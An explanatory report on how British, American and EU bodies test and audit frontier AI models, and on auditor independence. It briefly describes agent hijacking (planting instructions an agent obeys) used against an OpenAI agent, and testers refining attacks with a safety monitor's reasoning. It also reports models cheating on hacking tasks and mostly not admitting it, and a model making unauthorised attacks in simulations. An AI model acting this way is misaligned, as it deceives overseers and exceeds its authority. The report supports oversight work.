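Chip counts and cloud bills can show that someone has trained a large AI model, but finding out whether the model will help a user make a nerve agent requires testing it. Two public institutes do much of this testing for governments. Britain's AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, when the American government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

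Both institutes work by agreement with the companies they test. Neither is a regulator, and no law obliges an AI lab to give them an unreleased model or to act on what they find.

### How testers get access

An institute can test a model already on sale by using it as any customer would. If the developer has published the weights, as several Chinese companies have, testers can download them and run the model on their own computers. They need the lab's consent to test a model before release or without its safeguards, and they learn the most from these tests.

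Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American centre in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. In June, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Meta was the only major American developer without one. It is unclear whether Meta has signed since. The British institute tests models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic before wider deployment, according to Eastern Eye. The British government has also signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these are statements of intent that no court would enforce.

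By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. An ordinary version may refuse a question about nerve agents, so the tester learns little about what the model could have answered. Testing a version with its safeguards reduced or removed shows what a user could get from the model if the safeguards failed.

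The same agreements allow testing in classified settings with experts from other parts of the government, which a lab cannot easily buy. A chemist at an AI company may be able to tell that an answer is correct, but someone with access to secret weapons research can also tell whether it supplies the step that amateurs usually get wrong.

NIST's announcement sets no minimum time for a test. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some staff and outside testers for safety testing from months to days. Testers also need computing power, because a model often gets further on a problem when it can work for longer. In July 2026 the British institute warned that low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute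 warns*, 2026). A lab that limits access to a week therefore influences the result, even if it never interferes with the test.

The two institutes now differ most over publication. The British institute regularly names models and describes what they did wrong. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that in June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. The halt may not have been complete, since NIST's website lists an assessment of a Chinese model that came out a week later. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, but by September it had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without the text, it is hard for outsiders to judge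 whether a lab has followed the framework.

### From access to repair

In 2025 both institutes tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser and a computer on a customer's behalf. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI first got early access to learn how the system was built and later attacked the released version.

According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, an attacker could take control of the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the customer. To exploit the flaws, the testers combined ordinary hacking with agent hijacking, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads so that it obeys the attacker. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day.

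The British institute worked on a different risk, that someone might use ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5 to make a biological weapon. OpenAI gave it versions of the models that would answer any request, and let it read the written reasoning of the safety monitor, a second AI system that checks for dangerous conversations. The testers could also see in real time whether an attempt had set off the safeguards. This access let them improve their attacks much faster than an ordinary attacker, who gets only a refusal and has to guess which safeguard caused it. They found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, the enforcement of its policies and the training of its filters.

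The ChatGPT tests are a good example of technical partnership. The testers knew things OpenAI's engineers did not, and a company that wants secure products has good reason to fix a flaw that strangers could exploit. At Boeing, by contrast, delegates raised the right questions about MCAS, but the answers never left the company. The ChatGPT tests are weaker evidence of how a lab would respond to findings that would be expensive to act on. OpenAI could fix two security flaws in a day without delaying anything. If the testers had concluded that the model was too dangerous to sell, acting on that finding would have meant giving up a launch, and neither institute could have insisted on it. Nobody publishes a list of the findings that labs did not act on, so it is also impossible to work out how often they act on reports.

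OpenAI went further in 2026, when it voluntarily gave the evaluation group METR deep access to its internal monitoring of AI agents. Such agreements can give evaluators more access than most inspectors get, but only at companies that want to be inspected.

### When access stops

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 with relaxed safeguards for approved partners only, and did not give it to the UK's public testing institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

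Three weeks later it emerged that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British until American officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". It is not clear whether Anthropic was following that policy when it withheld Mythos 5.1 or had made its own decision. In its announcement, Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the government to widen access.

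The American government reversed its position in October, after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the developers could again share models early without coming into conflict with the administration. Narayan was "very confident" that testing would continue. But he also told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

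He had good reason to be careful. The British institute is the better-funded and more productive of the two, yet a request from another country's government was enough to shut it out. International inspectors face the same weakness when a state can refuse on its companies' behalf, but the British had no treaty to appeal to. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that in August Narayan had defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out a law. A British law could forbid the domestic sale of untested models, but it could not easily force a company in San Francisco to hand over a model that it was not selling in Britain.

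The American centre, CAISI, has found it easier to get models to test than to influence decisions with its results. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company took two models, Fable and Mythos, offline. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes the result as effectively a licensing regime. CAISI seems to have run its tests days earlier, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that the results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government had shown that it could block a model, which gave labs a strong reason to cooperate with it, but a lab that wanted its model back online would have done better to lobby the White House than to satisfy CAISI.

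### Did the labs keep their promises?

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would have their models tested before release, partly by outsiders (Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023)). Nine more companies later made the same eight commitments, which also included security and public reporting.

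*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged roughly 54 percent.

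The method gives the same score to a company that did nothing and one that did the work without disclosing it. This matters most for security, because companies have sensible reasons not to describe their defences in public. The zeros therefore show that the public had no way to check the promise two years after it was made, but they do not prove that eleven companies left their weights unprotected. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify. For the weights, a confidential security audit, similar to the nuclear inspectors' arrangements at enrichment plants, would probably work better than publication.

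The timing of safety disclosures is easier to check. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, describing it as experimental and as its most intelligent model. It did not publish a model card, the standard document on a model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April. The first version was six pages long and gave little detail about dangerous abilities. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking commitments it made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

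Members of the public were already using the model during the three-week delay, and safety information is most useful before they start. The delay was short, and no one has shown that it caused any harm. The label "experimental" made a major new product sound as if it did not yet need the full paperwork, much as "an addition to Speed Trim" did for Boeing. A promise to report on "significant" releases also lets the company decide which releases are significant.

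Newer scorecards give a similar picture, although they measure different things. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, in which outside experts grade the companies, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got a D or D−. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and the grades are partly a matter of opinion. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, run by academics, counts disclosures. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had made the criteria harder. Both suggest that a few labs take disclosure fairly seriously and many do not, as one would expect when there is no penalty for withholding information.

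### Duties a lab cannot decline

The European Union's AI Act binds any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. These companies' duties began in August 2025. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The AI Office can enforce its demands on companies, while the British and American institutes have no comparable powers. It starts by demanding documents and information. If these do not settle whether a company is complying, or if the office suspects a serious risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the programming interface or by other means. It can then require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A company that refuses access can be fined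 up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to sending the AI Office a risk report on each of their most powerful new models, usually before release, and to independent testing in most cases. They also commit to reporting serious incidents by set deadlines, from two days when a model disrupts critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the full code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

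Meta's refusal did not free it from the Act. It has to prove compliance in some other way and can expect more questions from the AI Office. This design is useful because a company that declines the cooperative route must still meet the obligation, much as in Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. Companies helped write the code, alongside academics and campaigners, so the usual worry that industry will soften the rules applies here too. The most obvious way to avoid the Act is to keep a model out of Europe. Meta withheld some new Llama models from Europe in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, and a lab could do the same with a model it did not want the AI Office to examine. The office's enforcement powers are only four months old, so there is little evidence of how boldly it will use them.

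California and New York have written narrower laws that focus on companies that earn more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10²⁶ operations.

| | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |
| Must publish a safety plan | No, but must give the AI Office documents on request | Yes | Yes |
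| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Can officials test the model? | Yes | No | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

For a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. California's maximum is small enough for such a lab to treat as a running cost, although a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general might hurt it more than the fine.

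California's law requires each large developer to write its own safety plan and lets the state fine developers that don't follow theirs. This makes voluntary commitments enforceable without requiring legislators to know how to test a model, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. The law protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, which is important because officials cannot carry out their own inspections. The 2023 pledges included neither fines nor protections for employees.

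### Are the institutes captured?

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what regulatory capture would look like and how companies might achieve it. Most of the experts worried about weak rules or none at all, rather than the barriers to competition that Stigler wrote about. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda by influencing which problems policymakers think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten influence over academics, and nine the management of information. Seven thought that officials defer to people from the industry because of their status.

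Seventeen interviews can show which channels of influence informed people notice, but not how much policy the companies have changed. The study covers policymaking in general and does not directly examine the institutes that test AI models, but several of the channels apply to them, especially information and status.

Both institutes hire from the labs. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research on OpenAI's models. By early 2024 the British institute had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford, according to one of its progress reports (AI Security Institute). People also move the other way. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British one as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft the same year. He said he would give the money to charity, and Britain's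 appointments watchdog told him not to lobby the government on the companies' behalf for two years after leaving office.

A testing institute would be hard to run without such people, since few others know how to get past a model's safeguards. They are hard to keep because AI companies pay more. In 2025 the British institute said in its job adverts that most offers fell between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. Anthropic was advertising some research jobs in San Francisco at $315,000 to $560,000, around three times as much, not counting shares. Nobody has shown that a tester has softened a finding in the hope of getting such a job, and finding an embarrassing flaw may also make a tester more attractive to hire.

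A ban on hiring from labs would do more harm than good, as one American case suggests. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the top job at CAISI after four days. According to The Daily Signal, the Commerce Department said it had decided to go in a different direction and praised the scientific leadership of his replacement, Chris Fall. Fall left within months. Transformer attributes the decision to replace Burns partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. If so, the decision protected the centre from one company's influence but exposed it to political influence.

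The institutes' dependence on goodwill is a more direct danger, because a lab that dislikes a report can refuse access to its next model. So far the British institute has still published results that labs may dislike. In July 2026 it reported that all five frontier models it had tested for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. It also published an incident report about the behaviour of AI agents in its own tests, followed by an update on its security changes (AI Security Institute). A captured institute would be unlikely to publish any of these, but the reassurance is limited because outsiders cannot see which results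 it agreed to keep private.

Public money gives the British institute some of this independence. The American centre, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A loan raises this year's total to about $15 million. The published documents on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. The labs wrote those documents, and some of CAISI's findings may be classified, but such a gap is to be expected given the difference in budgets.

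A small institute also has to borrow tools from industry. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemical risks, through a partnership with the American centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)). The test is meant to help government agencies judge how dangerous a model is. Meta bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025, so a lab whose models the government wants to test owns part of a company that helps design the tests. The test may be excellent, but the centre should still have its own chemists check the questions and keep a separate set that no company has seen.

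The American centre's official duties create a further conflict. It is meant to be industry's main point of contact in the government and to reach voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also gives it the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An aircraft inspector who also had to defend Boeing against foreign regulators would struggle to convince people that he was independent. The government wrote this conflict into the centre's instructions, so it exists even if no company has corrupted the centre.

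By November 2026 the centre had no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that its findings could be altered or toned down to please the tech industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring it more money and attention. Both could be right. The White House has shown that it will act against a lab when it wants to, so the arrangement is probably better described as political control than as capture by industry. The effect is similar for anyone who wants to know whether a model is safe, because the people who tested it cannot tell them.

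The British institute's main reply to such criticism has been to limit its claims. When the government founded the institute, it said the institute would not be a regulator and would not declare any system safe. This prevents a lab from using a test as a certificate and reflects how little a few weeks of testing can prove, but it does not help with access. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. From a lab's point of view, a competent tester with no power to stop a release is close to the ideal inspector, because it finds flaws for free and lends the lab some credibility.

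Congress is considering bills that would give inspectors more power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that would set up a testing regime in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They would replace the voluntary approach that the White House reaffirmed in its September accord with the companies. The draft SAFE AI Act, one of the three, would place government evaluators inside the labs to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. This would deal with late access and short tests, but it would also create the close, repeated contact that Ayres and Braithwaite associated with capture. Besides rotating the evaluators, the government could guard against capture by letting them publish without the Commerce Secretary's approval. The bill has only one Republican sponsor so far, and most of its provisions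 would take effect 18 months after it became law.

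## Auditors hired by the AI companies they check

The British and American institutes that test AI models need the labs' consent, and a government can cut off their access. In September 2026 the White House and six AI companies agreed on a further check that involves no public inspectors. Each company will hire an external auditor, a firm or institute that examines the company against a standard and reports its findings. These auditors should be more independent than Boeing's delegates, who were Boeing employees, but each company will still choose and pay its own auditor.

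### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, now part of SpaceX.

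The two-page text contains four commitments. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. A committee of independent board members receives reports from all these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

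American companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board. Unlike accountants, though, AI auditors have very few detailed published standards to follow.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although both had made the 2023 White House commitments. Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch that day, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The two companies' absence from the accord also affects the labs whose work they host. An auditor checking how well Anthropic protects its model weights may need evidence from Amazon's data centres, but Amazon has made no commitment under the accord to provide it.

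The accord included no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met the government's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| What each company has agreed to | Due |
|---|---|
| A safety team on its own staff, to keep watch over its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
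| A public plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a target only) | 31 January 2027 |

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises company auditing in the United States, so he will know how much the accord leaves out.

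### What the companies left open

The largest gap is that the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, but the company decides what those controls are. A lab could decide to review 1 percent of its AI agents' activity for hacking attempts, review exactly 1 percent, and pass. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which may raise the minimum, but the companies would then be setting the standards they are audited against.

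The deadline for hiring an auditor also comes a month before the deadline for having minimum standards. Some companies will probably ask their new auditor to help write the standards, and that auditor would later be checking its own work.

The accord doesn't give auditors the right to see any specific material, so a lab could open its training logs or just hand over a folder of policies. The findings go to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish them. As Stan points out, the accord also sets no date by which auditors must finish, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

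There is no penalty either. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". When reporters asked why the companies could be trusted to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The promises may have slightly more legal force than he suggested. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken public promises about privacy as deception. A company would therefore be taking a legal risk if it announced an audit and never commissioned one, but probably not if it commissioned a weak one.

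In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She gives the example of an audit firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system.

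Avani Desai runs Schellman, an assessment firm that sells AI audits, and stricter rules about who may audit would help accredited firms like hers. Fortune discloses this. Schellman also certified Anthropic in January 2025 under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Her criticism is still correct, and her firm's work illustrates it. An ISO 42001 audit checks whether a company has sensible procedures and follows them, not whether a particular model could help someone make a nerve agent. Yet a company might plausibly offer the certificate as its external audit.

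### The bill that failed the same day

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a much stricter bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. The bill is called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

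The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to each new frontier model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner told the Senate that the request had "been as pared down as possible". Cruz replied that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of state laws.

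Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would regulate themselves if doing so lowered their share price. The same question applies to an auditor who might have to give one of these companies a bad report just before it sells shares.

Senators from both parties had been working on a compromise that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). An audit report would be an obvious form of proof. But the talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

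Warner will have to reintroduce his bill if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. His chances should then be better, because Democrats won both houses in November. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is in line to replace Cruz as chair. She wants NIST to write safety standards, and an independent audit to confirm that a model meets them before its developer may release it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). At least one Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, also supports mandatory testing before release. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who opposes federal legislation, could veto any that passes.

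A law like Cantwell's would supply the missing standard and penalty. It would also make the choice of auditor matter much more, because a favourable report would allow a company to start selling a product worth billions of dollars. Compulsory audits have gone badly wrong before when the audited company hired the auditor.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required every factory with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor visits three times, measures the factory's air and water pollution, and writes a report for the state regulator, which can order a badly polluting factory to close. Until the reforms described below, each factory chose its own auditor and negotiated the fee.

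Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new arrangement for two years, starting in 2009. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant could not reward or punish them. Engineers then revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also linked the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

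Engineers repeated measurements at plants in both groups to compare the two systems. Auditors hired by the plants they checked reported that 7 percent of those plants broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit.

On these figures, the regulator could learn almost nothing from a favourable report. Out of 100 plants, 41 met the limit, but auditors reported that 93 did. Even if every plant reported as a violator really was one, only 41 of the 93, or 44 percent, met the limit. That is barely higher than the 41 percent of all plants that met it.

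Auditors in the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met a pollution limit. That figure covers several pollutants. If it also held for particulates alone, the 52 false reports would fall to about 10, and about four in five favourable reports would be true.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them, where the plant did not control their income and someone might check their readings. The trial therefore changed how individual auditors behaved and did not simply replace dishonest auditors with honest ones.

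After the two years, a survey of plants in both groups found that those in the new system had also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for the whole scheme.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so anyone who wants to copy the trial can't tell from its results how well any one of them would work alone.

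Evidence from other industries supports the same conclusion, though it is weaker because the auditors were not randomly assigned. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did, and when the same individual had audited the factory before.

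Having more auditors to choose from may not make audits stricter. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests and found that garages with more local competitors had higher pass rates. A garage that failed a car was also more likely to lose the customer if another garage was nearby.

### Would AI auditors do the same?

AI auditors will have the same basic conflict of interest as those in Gujarat, but in different circumstances. Auditors in Gujarat could invent numbers cheaply, and were often paid too little to measure properly. The accord's auditors will probably be well-known organisations on large contracts, so inventing results would be a foolish risk. They are more likely to accept a narrow scope, pass a doubtful control, or soften a sentence after a call from the client.

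These subtler failures are harder to catch. In Gujarat, an engineer with the right equipment could repeat a particulate measurement within weeks and compare it with a numerical limit. Auditors have no agreed number for judging whether an AI company's controls "work", so two competent auditors could honestly disagree, and the model may have changed by the time the second one arrives. A re-check would be convincing for a narrow factual claim, such as whether a filter blocks a fixed set of questions, but much less convincing for a judgement about the whole company.

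The small number of labs and auditors is another problem. Random assignment worked in Gujarat because there were hundreds of plants and plenty of qualified auditors. The accord has six signatories, and only a few organisations have the skills to test a frontier model thoroughly. If there were five qualified auditors, a lab would have a one in five chance of getting the same one again each year. Each lab would also be a large part of the market, so an auditor that lost one as a client might have to dismiss staff.

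The biggest difference is that Gujarat's regulator could close a plant after an honest report, which is why the dirtiest plants cleaned up. Under the accord, an honest report goes to a committee of the company's own board. Better auditors would still help by giving the directors better information, but the trial gives no reason to expect a company to change its behaviour when nobody outside it can see the report or act on it.

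### Making auditors more independent

A simple calculation shows what a remedy has to achieve. Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem. Let V be the future profit it expects from the client and p the chance that an honest report would lose the client. Let q be the chance that someone later exposes a dishonest report, and L what the auditor would lose in that case. Leaving conscience aside, honesty pays if

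q × L > p × V

Suppose a client is worth $20 million in future profit and an honest report has a 50 percent chance of losing that client. Honesty then costs the auditor $10 million on average. If dishonesty has only a 5 percent chance of being exposed, exposure would have to cost the auditor more than $200 million to make dishonesty unprofitable on average. Re-checks that raised the chance of exposure to 25 percent would lower that threshold to $40 million. If someone other than the client chose the auditor, the chance of losing the client over an honest report would fall close to zero, and the auditor would have little to gain from pleasing the client.

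Pooled fees would come closest to the Gujarat arrangement. The labs would pay into a fund, and an independent body would choose and pay the auditors. This would cost little more than the present plan, since the labs are paying for audits anyway. It would be harder to persuade a lab to show its most valuable secrets to a firm it did not choose. The lab would need a right to reject an auditor with ties to a competitor, and the fund would need to limit how often a lab could use that right. Some evaluators avoid client fees. METR, which examined OpenAI's monitoring, has said it does not take payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Donations can support a few such groups, but probably not regular audits of every large developer.

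Rotation reduces V, because an auditor that must leave soon has less future business to protect. American law makes the partner in charge of a company's audit step down after five years but lets the accounting firm stay. Changing the whole firm costs more. When the US Government Accountability Office asked the largest accounting firms in 2003, nearly all expected the first year of an audit to cost over 20 percent more under compulsory firm rotation. The firms had an interest in giving a high figure, but a new auditor does have to learn how the client works. In AI, each change of firm would also let more outsiders learn a lab's secrets. Rotating individuals within the firm seems the better compromise, and the factory audits suggest it would help.

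Lawmakers could raise L by letting investors or victims sue an auditor that misses an obvious danger. But an auditor cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of a $200 million judgment would not have its full effect on a research institute with $10 million in the bank. Large accounting firms could pay more, but they would respond by buying insurance, narrowing their audits and filling their reports with disclaimers. Insurers would also struggle to price the risk, since nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is.

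Accreditation deals with competence more than independence. An official body would decide which firms are qualified and could withdraw accreditation from those that did poor work. On the day of the accord, Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, suggested some kind of certification, possibly similar to the international standards for quality management. Deciding whom to accredit is difficult. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave and accountants understand controls and evidence, but that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. Strict requirements written too early might favour large accounting firms over the small groups that know how to break a model's safeguards.

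### How America came to audit its auditors

The United States has already tried to fix this problem in company accounting. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding huge debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for the company, and an honest audit could have lost it both sources of income.

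Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also requires a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, to hire the auditor and set its fee. The law created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers auditors, writes standards for them, inspects a selection of their audits and can fine or ban them. The board inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. A levy on listed companies and brokers pays for most of its work, so it does not depend on the auditors for money.

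The company still pays its own auditor, but the board now checks the auditor's work. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 percent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. In those audits, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, though the opinion may still have been correct. The figures overstate the problem across the market because inspectors choose riskier audits more often. The rates are still high for a profession with detailed rules and more than a century of experience, and a new profession of AI auditors is unlikely to do better.

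Public oversight can also drive auditors out of the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those that left tended to do worse work than those that stayed, so investors probably gained. AI has far fewer auditors, so losing some could do more harm.

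An overseer for AI auditors would need staff who could recognise a bad audit, but the labs, the auditors and the public institutes all want to hire the same people. It would make sense to start with the institutes, which could repeat a few of each auditor's tests, chosen without warning, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Trump said in September that he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could take on this work, but he did not say who would sit on it or what powers it would have.

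### How deep an audit should go

Even an independent auditor can do a superficial job. Suppose a lab states that a monitoring system watches all its internal AI agents for hacking attempts. The cheapest audit would read the policy and interview the manager responsible. A better one would pick 200 of the agents' runs at random and look for the monitor's record of each. If the monitor had missed 2 percent of all runs, the chance of finding at least one of them would be

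1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

The auditor could also stage hacking attempts without warning the monitoring team. None of this would catch a lab that had left its most sensitive runs off the list. To find such omissions, the auditor would need to compare the list with electricity use or a cloud provider's bills.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for these differences. Miles Brundage used to advise OpenAI on policy and now campaigns for independent audits. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems and roughly matches the best of what outside evaluators already do. Level 2 requires more access to confidential information and examines the company as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues consider it a reasonable near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At level 4, verification would be continuous and would hold up even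 if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The upper levels depend partly on technical methods that researchers have not yet developed.

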